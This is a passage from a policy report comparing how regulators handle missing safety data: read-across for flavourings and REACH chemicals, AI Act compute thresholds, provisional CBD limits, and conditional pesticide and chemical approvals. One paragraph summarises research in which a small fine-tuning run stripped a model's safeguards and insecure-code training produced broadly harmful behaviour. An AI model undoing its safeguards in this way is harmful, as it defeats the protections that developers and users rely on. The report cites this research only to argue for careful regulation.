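Applying any threshold also requires a reliable estimate of how much people consume. JECFA and EFSA start from the quantity that manufacturers produce, spread over the population. The panel found that in some cases this grossly underestimates the intake of people who regularly eat a flavoured product, so it made a second estimate from the amounts that companies add to food. Of 23 flavourings in the 2017 opinion, companies had supplied those amounts for only six, and the panel could not make the second estimate for the other 17. The estimated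 intakes of two of the six exceeded the threshold for their class.

### When REACH accepts read-across

Under REACH, the producer proposes the group. Annex XI lets the producer omit a required test if it can predict the result from data on a similar substance. Similarity may rest on a shared chemical feature, on common breakdown products, or on a regular pattern in which an effect grows stronger or weaker across the group. The study of the similar substance must cover the main measurements of the missing test and last about as long, and the producer must document its reasoning.

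Besides similar chemical structures, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) wants an explanation of why the substances should have the same effect in the body, with data to support it. One good explanation is that the body quickly converts both substances into the same compound. Another is that different compounds act in the same way, which is usually harder to prove.

Predicting a chemical's hazards from data on similar chemicals can fail, as the solvent hexane shows. Hexane has a chain of six carbon atoms, while pentane has five and heptane has seven. The body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves, an effect that pentane and heptane do not have to any comparable degree. A company that relied only on chain length, and so assumed that hexane's toxicity falls between that of pentane and heptane, would miss its most important hazard.

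In 2017 ECHA reported that companies had used read-across for at least one property of 63% of the substances it analysed. The agency often rejects the argument when it checks, and has repeatedly named poorly justified read-across as a common fault in registration dossiers. These rejections can't be used to estimate how often read-across fails overall, because ECHA examines only some dossiers and picks many of them on suspicion of a data gap. After a rejection, the company normally has to run the test.

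Read-across also lets a company select its evidence. If a substance has four close relatives and one did badly in a test, the company can build its argument on the other three. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results on every close relative and ask why the company chose its source substance. An authority that already has the dossiers on all the relatives can check the answer.

### The presumption for large AI models

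Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing:

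training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies.

Like the structural alert in FGE.19, the training-compute figure is available before anyone has run a safety test, but it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. A developer may use a great deal of computing on a model that turns out weak, or use better methods to get strong abilities from much less. A small model can also gain some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, which takes little computing. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria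 such as its abilities and number of users.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. To rebut the presumption, the developer can submit arguments with the notification that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

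The producers of myrtenal had an easier task in one respect, because EFSA had published a strategy specifying which genotoxicity tests to run, and a clear negative result settled the question. The AI Act has no equivalent list of tests for a developer that wants to rebut the presumption. Poor scores on a range of demanding tests would help, but the reviewer would have to be satisfied that the developer had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. However, the default restricts an AI developer less. The five flavourings were subject to limits on their use, while a developer whose rebuttal fails can still release its model if it meets the additional duties.

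### When evidence on one model can serve another

The EU's voluntary code of practice also allows a form of read-across. Under its Safety & Security Chapter, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well enough with a reference model that has normally been through the full risk assessment. The developer may then do less new work on the qualifying model and does not have to bring in independent external evaluators.

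The developer must know the reference model well, which is easiest if it built that model itself. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause a systemic risk. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference between the models in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

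These conditions resemble those in REACH, but similarity is harder to establish between models than between chemicals. A pure chemical has the same structure wherever it is tested, whereas a developer can change a model after testing and keep the same name, and a small change can have a large effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could largely undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and the model began to give harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. Like hexane, the altered models behaved quite differently from their very close relatives.

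How much evidence can carry over depends on what it is evidence of. If a reference model could not help someone build a weapon, a model with consistently lower scores probably can't either. Evidence about conduct is less portable, because a weaker model is not necessarily more honest or obedient. Evidence about safeguards belongs to the particular arrangement that the developer tested. A reasonable division might look like this:

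| How the new model differs from the reference | What can carry over | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fewer users and no new tools | Most results | Any safeguard that the developer changed |
| Smaller model trained on the reference's outputs | An upper limit on abilities, if benchmarks support it | Conduct and safeguards |
| Further training in a specialist field | Some results on unrelated abilities | Abilities in that field, conduct and safeguards |
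| Same model with new tools or longer working time | Results on what it can do without them | What it can do with them |
| A more capable successor | Test methods | Almost everything else |

Quick benchmarks are the weak point in the code's rule. They may show that two models are equally good at biology questions but miss a difference in how well each can plan a long experiment. Chemists handle a similar problem with a bridging study, a smaller test on both substances to see whether they behave alike. An AI developer could do the same by running two or three of the full evaluations on both models. It should choose these evaluations, and the largest difference it will accept, before it sees the results. If the difference is larger than that in any of the evaluations, the developer can no longer use the older evidence in place of the missing data.

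The developer usually makes this comparison itself, and an outsider without access to both models cannot repeat it. A reviewer should at least see the benchmark scores, the list of changes and the reasons for choosing that reference model. The AI Office also needs to know which models rely on which reference, because a later discovery about a reference model would reopen the case for every model that relies on it. When perillaldehyde failed its animal study, EFSA already knew which nine substances depended on it.

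## Provisional limits when applicants do not supply the data

A regulator that cannot tell at what dose a product becomes harmful may set a limit low enough to make harm unlikely, then revise the limit when better evidence is available. Food safety agencies in the EU and the UK have done this for cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating cannabis compound that companies sell in oils, capsules, drinks and sweets. EU law treats CBD as a novel food because few people consumed it before 15 May 1997, so companies need authorisation before selling it.

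### The data EFSA asked for

By 2022 EFSA was assessing 19 CBD applications. *Statement on safety of cannabidiol as a novel food* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, June 2022) explains why EFSA's expert panel could not yet reach a conclusion on safety. Many of the human studies had tested Epidyolex, a CBD medicine for severe epilepsy. They found effects on the liver, gut and nervous system, and the panel could not identify a harmless dose. In animals, CBD had harmed reproduction and development. EFSA "stopped the clock" on all 19 applications, according to HBW Insight's *EU CBD Novel Food Applications On Hold As EFSA Considers Health Risks*, and asked the applicants for more data.

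Nearly four years later, EFSA's webinar slides *Risk assessment of cannabidiol (CBD) as a novel food* (2026) reported that applicants had submitted no data to address the gaps. Applicants had given EFSA other evidence, including 90-day studies on rats. Nobody has shown that the missing studies exist, so these are data gaps rather than withheld evidence.

EFSA searched research published between August 2021 and June 2024 for data to fill the gaps. Many of the new studies were short or tested people who were also taking medicines, and the panel concluded that the gaps remained. In February 2026, it published a provisional limit for high-purity CBD in general rather than leaving the applications on hold (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, *Update of the statement on safety of cannabidiol as a novel food*, 2026).

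### How EFSA calculated 2 mg a day

The panel started from five of the companies' 90-day rat studies. The liver was the organ that CBD affected most consistently, and the panel used data from female rats. It estimated the dose at which the liver's weight, relative to the body, would rise by 10%. To be cautious, it took the lower end of the range of plausible values, about 11 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, and divided this by an uncertainty factor of 400:

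11 mg/kg ÷ (100 × 2 × 2) = 0.0275 mg/kg per day

0.0275 mg/kg × 70 kg = 1.925 mg, or about 2 mg per day

The 400 has three parts:

- **100 for differences between species and between people.** By convention this is 10 for each. The panel found the human studies too weak to justify a different figure for species. People also vary in the liver enzymes that process CBD, and medicines can interfere with those enzymes.
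- **2 for the length of the studies.** The rats took CBD for 90 days, whereas a person might take it for years.
- **2 for remaining uncertainty.** CBD might harm other organs at doses too low to affect the liver.

A study of male mice shows why the panel worried about organs other than the liver. CBD reduced sperm quality at 15 mg/kg, the lowest dose tested and not far above the 11 mg/kg starting point. The final factor of 2 lowers the limit from about 3.9 mg to 1.9 mg, but its size is a judgement. No study shows that half the dose that affects the liver is low enough to avoid harming other organs.

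### What the limit covers

The limit applies only to food supplements. When a company adds a novel food to ordinary food, EU rules require safety data for everyone who might eat it, because regulators do not rely on labels to stop children or pregnant women from eating it. Supplement makers can restrict their claim to particular users.

Even in supplements, the panel could not establish safety for people under 25, pregnant or breastfeeding women, or anyone taking medication. The age limit is higher than usual because young adults' nervous systems are still developing.

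A producer who proposes 2 mg a day must still show that:

- the CBD is at least 98% pure;
- the production process is safe;
- the finished product contains no nanoparticles, which could change how the body absorbs CBD;
- the product does not damage DNA.

In November 2025 EFSA rejected a synthetic CBD partly because the companies had not fully established its identity, according to NutraIngredients' *Regulation expert* (2025). In *Safety of cannabidiol isolate from Cannabis sativa L. as a novel food* (2026), published three months after the provisional limit, EFSA's panel could not establish safety because it was unsure which formulations the applicant would sell and whether they would contain small particles. A lower dose does not solve that problem, because the panel could not tell whether the applicant had tested the right material.

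### The first applicant to use it

EFSA published its first positive opinion on CBD in September 2026. The Irish company Chanelle McCoy had applied in March 2020 to sell synthetic CBD at up to 25 mg a day. *Safety of synthetic cannabidiol as a novel food* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that EFSA asked the company for studies of reproduction and development and for a human clinical study. The company supplied neither. Instead, it cut the proposed dose to 2 mg a day and limited the product to people over 25 who were not pregnant or breastfeeding. The panel accepted this response on both missing items, writing that it "considers it sufficient".

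The company did supply much of what EFSA wanted. When a test on human blood cells gave an unclear result for DNA damage, the panel asked for a repeat, which was negative. The company's 90-day rat study gave a starting point of 10.5 mg/kg. Dividing this by 400 gave 0.026 mg/kg, or 1.8 mg for a 70 kg adult, which the panel rounded up to 2 mg.

Cutting the dose and the number of users closed these gaps by narrowing the safety claim. This makes sense for pregnancy, because the product is no longer meant for pregnant women. It works less well for fertility, because men and women over 25 who want children may still take the product. Without a reproductive study, they have only the low dose to rely on. That dose is more than 500 times lower than the one that reduced sperm quality in mice, but a single mouse study cannot show that this margin is wide enough.

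Hancocks (2026), in *‘Turning point’ for CBD as EFSA publishes first positive safety opinion*, reports that some industry experts questioned whether EFSA had required as much evidence from Chanelle McCoy as from earlier applicants. Their concern is reasonable with respect to timing, since an applicant that EFSA rejected in 2025 had no final limit to rely on. But such a limit would not have helped an applicant that could not say exactly what its product contained.

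The European Commission and member states must still decide whether to authorise the product. In November 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that CBD foods could not carry an organic label while they remained unauthorised, as UA.News' *EU Court bans organic labeling of unauthorized CBD foods* reports.

### The British limit and the Public List

The UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) advised adults in 2020 to take no more than 70 mg of CBD a day. In October 2023, after its scientific advisers considered new evidence, it cut this to a provisional 10 mg.

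By then many British shops were selling CBD. The FSA had set up a Public List for England and Wales of products already on sale and linked to a credible application. Listed products are still unauthorised, but the FSA advises local authorities to concentrate on unlisted ones. As with the EU's footnoted flavourings, companies can sell while the assessment continues. France, by contrast, ordered shops to remove CBD foods in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *Съдът на ЕС* (2026).

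At first, the list made it harder for companies to follow the new limit. The FSA treated a changed product as a new one, so a company that reduced a product's dose risked losing its place on the list (Business of Cannabis' *UK CBD* (2026)). The agency began to allow such changes in July 2025, 21 months after it had lowered the limit (FSA's *Food Standards Agency updates guidance allowing CBD businesses to reformulate products* (2025)). Even after that, local authorities told the FSA that some drinks, sweets and gummies contained more than 10 mg in a single serving.

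The FSA has published 14 positive safety assessments of CBD products. But in January 2026 it found that Farmabios and Dragonfly Biosciences had not shown that their data were sound. It therefore could not establish safety, and products linked to their applications faced removal from sale. CBD Industries asked for 24 mg a day, which the FSA refused, but it accepted 10 mg.

In September, FSA's *CBD novel food applications* (2026) recommended that ministers in England and Wales authorise the first three products, which account for about 3,000 items on the Public List. Labels would have to state the 10 mg limit and warn people under 18, people taking medication, and anyone pregnant, breastfeeding or trying to conceive. Ministers make the final decision, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

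Their decision may not matter for long. On 20 November the UK and the EU announced an agreement to align their food rules. The FSA had said beforehand that, unless the agreement made an exception, British authorisations for novel foods would lapse and companies would need EU ones. Hancocks (2026), in *The UK’s once-distinct CBD sector on course to follow Europe’s low-dose lead*, expects the lower European dose to prevail.

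### Five years of exclusive use

All three British applicants have asked for protection of the studies they paid for. If ministers agree, only the applicant may sell that novel food for five years. A rival can sell the food sooner if it gets its own authorisation without using the protected data, or if the applicant lets it use them.

Companies still waiting for an assessment objected strongly. According to the FSA's *Summary of stakeholder responses* (2026), they feared a temporary monopoly for whoever came first in the queue, and one warned that most products on the Public List could no longer legally stay on sale. Supporters of protection argued that without it, competitors would "piggyback" on expensive private research. Some respondents suggested access to toxicology data on reasonable terms, much as companies share the cost of studies under REACH. The FSA has not yet decided how the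 Public List will work after the first authorisations.

A rival that cannot reach a deal may have to repeat the work. Chanelle McCoy's main 90-day study used 80 rats, and a second company testing nearly identical CBD would probably need about as many. In the EU, Chanelle McCoy has claimed its studies as proprietary, and the panel stated that it could not have reached its conclusion without them. *Safety of cannabidiol isolated from Cannabis sativa L. as a novel food* notes that another applicant, Pharmahemp, which applied in 2020, did not request protection for proprietary data.

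Protection gives a company a reason to run a study that might also help its competitors. EFSA has promised to review the provisional limit when the missing data arrive, whoever supplies them, so a company that paid for a reproductive study could raise the limit for the whole industry. Companies can also share the cost. The European Industrial Hemp Association (EIHA) formed a consortium that has spent nearly €3 million on studies for its EU and UK applications, according to HempToday's *European food safety panel sets ultra-low daily limit for CBD, tightening approvals*.

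### Objections to the two limits

EIHA calls the EU limit disproportionately low and has proposed 17.5 mg a day. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients' *EFSA proposes ‘extremely low’ CBD limit, citing safety concerns* (2025) objected that EFSA had relied on a single effect, excluded many studies without explaining why, and used a factor of 400 instead of the standard 200. He also predicted that consumers would lose interest in such a small dose.

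EFSA answers that the usual factor does not allow for so many unanswered questions about other organs. It does not consider consumer interest, because the law limits its assessment to health risks. EFSA's *Provisional safe level for cannabidiol as a novel food* adds that applicants are responsible for filling the data gaps.

British applicants made similar complaints about the FSA's 10 mg limit. One called it "absurdly low", and several objected that it assumed a 70 kg adult. Trade associations asked how confidential studies had led the FSA to cut its earlier figure so sharply. The FSA kept the limit and said it would consider changing its advice if relevant new evidence appeared. The objection about body weight could also support a lower limit for people under 70 kg, since a fixed dose gives them more per kilogram.

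The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot fully check a limit that depends on unpublished studies. This applies to companies that did not pay for the studies as well as to consumers.

Both groups of critics point to countries that allow higher doses. Australia lets pharmacists sell approved CBD products of up to 150 mg a day without a prescription, and a Canadian advisory committee accepted up to 200 mg. But the Canadian recommendation covers at most 30 days and tells people to discuss their other medicines with a pharmacist. Neither country's approach is a good model for a supplement that people may take for years without professional advice.

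A 28-day trial of 201 adults offers a rough comparison. A dose of 5 mg/kg a day, or 350 mg for a 70 kg adult, affected liver enzymes in healthy people who were taking no other drugs.

| Limit or proposal | mg per day | How many times lower than 350 mg |
|---|---|---|
| EU provisional limit | 2 | 175 |
| UK provisional limit | 10 | 35 |
| Swiss recommendation | 12 | 29 |
| EIHA proposal | 17.5 | 20 |
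| UK advice in 2020 | 70 | 5 |
| Australian pharmacy products | 150 | 2.3 |

If 350 mg had been harmless, the conventional factor of 10 for differences between people would have allowed 35 mg. But that dose affected the liver within a month, so the margin should be larger, though nobody knows by how much. *Cannabidiol in Foods and Food Supplements*, a review of the health risks, notes that 5 mg/kg was also the lowest dose tested in people for the approval of Epidyolex, and the highest harmless dose is still unknown. A trial at 10, 50 and 100 mg a day would do more to settle the argument than comparing countries' limits.

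### Why the same product has two limits

In 2024 the FSA assessed a synthetic CBD as safe at 10 mg, and EFSA later cleared the same one at 2 mg, so different products do not explain the different limits. The FSA says the two agencies used different datasets but considered the same harmful effects and data gaps.

The extra factor of 2 explains only part of the difference, since EFSA's limit would still be 3.9 mg without it. Reaching 10 mg from EFSA's starting point of 11 mg/kg would require dividing by only 77, which is less than the 100 conventionally used just for differences between species and between people. The FSA's advisers must therefore have started from a higher dose, used a smaller factor, or both.

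The fivefold difference would matter less if each agency published its limit as a range. The 10 mg limit reflects one committee's choices about which studies to use and how much to allow for what they leave out, but a shopper could reasonably take it as the point at which CBD becomes dangerous. The two agencies also handle new evidence about reproduction differently. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying CBD as a substance that may damage fertility or the unborn child. The FSA had already reviewed the evidence behind the proposal and found nothing new that required a change to its limit. But it advises people who are trying to conceive to avoid CBD, whereas EFSA's exclusions do not mention them.

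### Does a provisional limit bring in the missing data?

A company given a provisional limit can accept a low dose or pay for studies in the hope of a higher one. Chanelle McCoy accepted the low dose, and judging by EFSA's arithmetic, others might have reason to do the same. The table covers the case where the new studies find no harm at lower doses and leave the starting point at 11 mg/kg.

| Evidence the applicant supplies | Factor | Limit for a 70 kg adult |
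|---|---|---|
| None of the missing studies | 400 | 1.9 mg |
| Studies that remove the doubts about other organs | 200 | 3.9 mg |
| Those studies and a long-term one | 100 | 7.7 mg |

Studies of reproduction, hormones and the nervous system would cost a great deal and would, at best, double the permitted dose. They might also lower it by revealing harm. Even if a company added a long-term study, it would not reach the 10 mg that the FSA already accepts, let alone EIHA's 17.5 mg. To do so, it would need good human data to justify replacing part of the standard factor of 100, or better animal data that supported a higher starting point.

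However, companies that cannot make money at 2 mg still have a reason to supply the missing data. EIHA says it will work within the limit for now and do more studies to raise it. The British limit probably puts less pressure on companies to do such studies, because they can already sell at a dose closer to what many customers want. The industry regards 10 to 20 mg a day as the normal range for CBD supplements.

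A very low limit can also drive companies out of the authorisation process. The expert interviewed by NutraIngredients in 2025 argued that EFSA's demands were leading to illegal products and making companies abandon applications. EFSA cannot remove products from shops, and participants in its webinar asked why CBD was so freely available if nobody had authorised it. When enforcement is weak, a company can avoid both the low dose and the cost of the studies by selling without permission, so the limit restrains only companies that obey the law.

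Neither agency has set a date on which its provisional limit will expire. EFSA will review its figure when the data arrive, so a company that is content with 2 mg loses nothing if the data never arrive. A deadline would give such a company something to lose. For example, the permitted dose could fall, or the authorisation could lapse, if nobody supplied the reproductive studies within five years. American pesticide regulators attach such deadlines to conditional registrations.

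## Approvals granted before the missing data arrive

A conditional approval needs four things if the missing data are ever to arrive: a description of what is missing, a due date, limits on how people use the product in the meantime, and a consequence for missing the deadline. The producer may as well wait if there is no consequence, and the public bears the risk during that delay if there are no interim limits.

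Few schemes have all four parts:

| Scheme | Is the missing item named? | Deadline | Interim limits on use | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides | Yes, in the registration notice | Usually 1 to 4 years | The ordinary label | The EPA must issue a notice of intent to cancel the registration |
| EU pesticides | Yes, in the approval | Varies; may depend on guidance that does not yet exist | Sometimes | The Commission must withdraw or amend the approval |
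| New US chemicals | Often, in an order | Often a production volume, not a date | Yes | The company cannot exceed the volume |
| Chemicals carried over into UK REACH | Yes, the standard data for the tonnage | Repeatedly put off | None specific to the gap | So far, ministers have moved the date |
| AI models released under precautionary safeguards | Yes | None | Yes | Does not arise |

### The legal test for US pesticides

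US law lets the EPA grant a conditional registration in three situations. Two involve pesticides already on the market: a product identical or very similar to a registered one, and a new use for a registered one. In both cases, the EPA has to find that approval would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects.

The third situation is a new active ingredient, the substance that acts on the pest. Here the EPA must find that:

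- the company has not had enough time to produce the data since the agency began to require them;
- use of the pesticide in the meantime will not cause unreasonable adverse effects;
- that use is in the public interest.

The first condition should exclude a company that is withholding a finished study, because it cannot say that it lacked the time to run it. The second is awkward because the EPA must rule out unreasonable harm without data it has decided it needs. The EPA can defend that finding more easily when other studies show roughly how large the effect could be than when the missing study would be the only one on the question.

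The registration notice lists the missing data and the due dates. The company can ask for an extension or a waiver, and can sell the pesticide while it works on the studies. If the company has not met a condition by the deadline, the law requires the EPA to issue a notice of intent to cancel the registration.

### Whether the American data arrived

In 2010 an environmental group complained that the EPA overused conditional registrations and could not tell whether companies had met the conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, largely confirmed the second complaint in *Pesticides* (2013) but could not determine whether the first was true.

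The EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations, or 69%, as conditional. That count was far too high, because staff could not change a registration's status in the database after the company had supplied all the required data, and they had also used the label for other matters, such as a required change to the wording on a package. Nobody knew the true number. The EPA's product managers, about 20 people each responsible for some 800 registrations, used spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory to track which data companies still had to submit.

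Two cases show what this system could miss. The EPA conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002 and required two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012 the agency discovered that it had neither. It had also registered the insecticide acetamiprid in 2002, and ten years later it found that it had never reviewed a study on honeybees. The company was not at fault, because it had submitted the study in 2001. A tracking system therefore has to record when the regulator reviews a study as well as when the company submits it.

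The EPA discovered both lapses through the review that the law requires for every pesticide every 15 years. GAO came across them in documents on new active ingredients from the early 2000s, not in a random sample, so these two cases do not show how common such lapses were.

The EPA's own figures were much more reassuring. It checked 544 conditional registrations granted between 2004 and 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. The auditors could not verify this, partly because the agency couldn't find some of the supporting documents. After checking its files further, the EPA reported in 2014 that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data and that it had finished reviewing them. Most companies probably did submit their data, but the agency published the 96% figure without being able to show how it had calculated it.

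EPA officials told the auditors that they had sometimes made minor changes to a registration because of late data, but could not recall ever canceling one for that reason. The agency saw this as a sign that its original decisions were sound. That may be right, but the agency could not know what the studies it had not received or read would have shown.

Of the 19 people outside industry who answered the auditors' questionnaire, 17 were worried about late data, and some said that companies had little reason to take a due date seriously if nobody followed up on it. Four of the five industry respondents thought the public faced little risk, because the EPA must judge a pesticide safe enough before it grants even a conditional registration. The auditors chose whom to ask, so the answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

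The EPA has since fixed much of this. By June 2024 it had an automated system that reports the status of conditional registrations, and it had stopped granting them for new active ingredients, according to GAO's *Pesticides* (2013), a web page where the auditors track progress on their recommendations. The agency still grants them for new products and new uses. The improvement was slow. Auditors pointed out in 1986 that the EPA could monitor these data only by searching its files by hand, and the agency replied that it was developing an automated system.

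### Confirmatory information in the EU

The EU's equivalent is "confirmatory information". The European Commission can approve an active substance and ask the company for more data afterwards, but only if the requirement first arose during the evaluation or from new scientific and technical knowledge. The data must also be confirmatory, meaning they should increase confidence in a decision the existing evidence already supports. If the company does not provide them, the Commission has to withdraw or amend the approval.

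PAN Europe complained that the Commission used this procedure routinely to approve substances with serious gaps in their dossiers. It counted 25 approvals of synthetic pesticides between November 2013 and July 2015 and found requests for confirmatory information in 22 of them. In one of its examples, a company could wait until after approval to show that the batches it had tested matched the pesticide it sells, so it could have tested a purer and less toxic version.

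The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule them, agreed with much of this. Her February 2016 *Decision in case 12/2013/MDC on the practices of the European Commission* concluded that legislators had meant the procedure for exceptional cases in which the new data were unlikely to change the assessment. She wanted the Commission to prioritize obtaining missing information before it approved a substance.

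The Commission replied that it would request confirmatory information strictly in line with the law. For example, it may let a company supply a study later if new guidance on how to run the study was published after the company applied. PAN Europe did not believe that anything would change, but its count of 22 in 25 covered decisions made before the Commission's commitment, so the count could not show whether the Commission would keep that commitment.

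In November 2020 the European Ombudsman returned to the subject in her *Decision in joint cases 1570/2018/JF-JN and 1973/2018/JF-JN*, which found that the Commission was still using the procedure regularly. The Commission had changed the conditions of approval because of the late data in two of the ten cases she had asked it to report on. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but two changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the data merely confirm a decision. She also found that farmers could use a substance under inadequate conditions for years before the Commission tightened them.

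The main dispute was about drinking water. Treatment plants can turn pesticide residues into other compounds, some of which may be harmful. The Commission had approved several substances since 2015 without adequate data on this and had told the companies to supply the data once EFSA issued guidance. No guidance existed, so the companies' time limit had not started.

EFSA thought that companies could have used published research in the meantime. The Commission pointed out that EFSA had been dissatisfied with what companies submitted in 80 of 112 cases, and took this as proof that they needed guidance. The figure also suggests that companies managed without guidance in the other 32 cases. In October 2019 the Commission asked EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency to write the guidance within two years, and they published it in 2023.

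The Commission's best argument is that approving an active substance does not put a pesticide on sale. Each country must still authorise the products that contain the substance, which takes at least a year, so data with a short deadline can arrive before any farmer uses those products. This argument holds for data on a question such as whether two batches match, but not for data that depend on guidance still several years away. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry by suggesting that the Commission take particular care when data depend on such guidance.

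### The EU's proposed reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would keep the rule on confirmatory information, but most EU pesticide approvals would no longer have an end date. At present, most approvals expire after 10 or 15 years, and the company must apply for renewal with an updated dossier. Under the proposal, the Commission could still set an end date where the risk assessment left significant uncertainties, including those caused by data gaps.

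The Commission could also reassess part of an approval at any time and set a deadline for the data. If the data did not arrive by then, the Commission would have to withdraw the approval. US law also requires the EPA to act on an unmet condition, but the agency could not do so for foramsulfuron until it noticed that the studies were missing. The new EU sanction would apply only to substances that the Commission selected.

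The Commission argues for the change on the grounds that national authorities lack the staff to meet their deadlines, and that routine renewals take up time they could spend on newer and probably safer substances. The change is risky because regulators often discover that a study is missing through a scheduled review, as they did with foramsulfuron. If the EU ends routine renewals, it will need another way to notice that a company has not delivered its data, and an automated list of overdue data would be the obvious one.

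Member states want a narrower reform. Under the position they agreed in September 2026, only low-risk substances would get unlimited approvals, and others would get 15 years at first and 25 on renewal (The Brussels Times, *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*). EFSA would regularly search new scientific literature for signs of risk (Agri update, *Pesticidy povolené na dobu neurčitou?*, 2026). These searches would help EFSA find risks that outside scientists publish, but would not obtain a study that only the company can supply.

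The European Parliament will not vote on its position until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), and 52 medical and scientific societies have asked for a halt until there is an independent assessment of the health effects. Herbert Dorfmann, who is steering the proposal through Parliament, answers that the Commission could still withdraw an unlimited approval whenever new evidence showed a risk. Until the law changes, the existing expiry dates and the rule on confirmatory information still apply.

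### Orders on new chemicals in the United States

American law on new industrial chemicals relies more on interim limits. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency stepped in, so a lack of data worked in the company's favour. Congress then required the EPA to decide on every new chemical. Companies still don't have to run a standard set of tests before they apply, so the agency often has little data to judge by.

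If the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation of a chemical, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. The company usually negotiates the terms. An order may require gloves and respirators, restrict releases into water, or cap production until the company submits particular test results. The order binds only the company that receives it, so the EPA often adds a rule that requires other companies to notify the agency before they go beyond similar limits.

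A production cap works well in place of a deadline because the EPA doesn't have to press the company for the data. If the company wants to sell more, it has to run the test. But as with EFSA's 2 mg limit for CBD, a company that is content with small sales may never supply the data.

The EPA has changed when it issues orders for new chemicals. In the late 2010s it cleared some chemicals for the uses the company intended and relied on a separate rule to cover other foreseeable uses. In March 2021 it announced that it would stop doing this and issue orders where those other uses raised concerns. It also stopped assuming that employers would always provide adequate protective equipment, which gave it more reason to require it in orders. In December 2024 it adopted a rule barring new PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA, from the shorter reviews that some low-volume chemicals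 receive.

An order can also be too narrow. In 2009 the EPA and DuPont agreed on an order for GenX, a group of chemicals DuPont used in place of PFOA. It required the company to capture, destroy or recycle 99% of the GenX that would otherwise have escaped into air and waste water. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water, which was drawn from a river downstream of the plant. Chemours, which by then owned the plant, said the chemical was a by-product of another process there, which the order did not cover.

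### British registrations with little in them

Britain's regulator lacks the data behind many chemical registrations, although the data exist. When Britain left the EU's chemicals system at the start of 2021, it copied REACH into its own law but lost access to the European Chemicals Agency's database. British companies could carry over their EU registrations by supplying basic details first and the full data later.

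Many of the companies had never owned the data. They had usually registered a chemical in the EU as a group, in which some paid for the studies and the rest bought the right to refer to them, often for EU purposes only. To complete a British dossier, a company may have to buy that right again or repeat the test. The government has estimated the total cost to industry at between £1.3 billion and £3.5 billion, most of it for information that a European authority already holds.

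Successive governments have responded by moving the deadlines, which depend on the chemical's tonnage and hazards. The original deadlines were October 2023, 2025 and 2027. In 2023 the government postponed them to October 2026, 2028 and 2030. In 2025 the government consulted on another delay, preferring October 2029, 2030 and 2031, to allow time for a cheaper system that would require less hazard data. The last complete dossiers would then be due almost 11 years after Britain left the EU system.

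The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which runs UK REACH, reports in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that most dossiers still contained little data at the end of 2025. HSE therefore checked compliance only for novel substances, those that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021. It completed 13 checks in 2025, six of which led to a total of 17 requests for data. Since 2021 it has checked 51 of the 116 novel registrations and asked for more data on 11.

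Some of the novel dossiers described studies that were still under way when the company registered, but didn't include the expected dates of the final reports. HSE had to remind companies to provide them.

Companies can keep selling chemicals while their files are incomplete, as with CBD products on the British Public List. The delay is less dangerous for chemicals that European regulators have already examined, because a British company can read the published summaries and follow the same precautions. It matters more when the regulator wants to restrict a chemical and needs the full studies to justify the restriction. Repeated extensions are also unfair to companies that paid for data early, and they encourage the rest to expect more extensions.

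HSE can reduce the cost by accepting studies done for the EU. It had asked one company for a test on cells, while the EU had asked the same company for an animal study. The company sent HSE the animal study, and HSE accepted it. An agreement with the EU or with the owners of the data could let HSE use more of these studies, though the owners would expect payment.

### AI models released under precautionary safeguards

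In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used before. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. It added filters that check requests and answers for a narrow range of dangerous weapons information, and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent.

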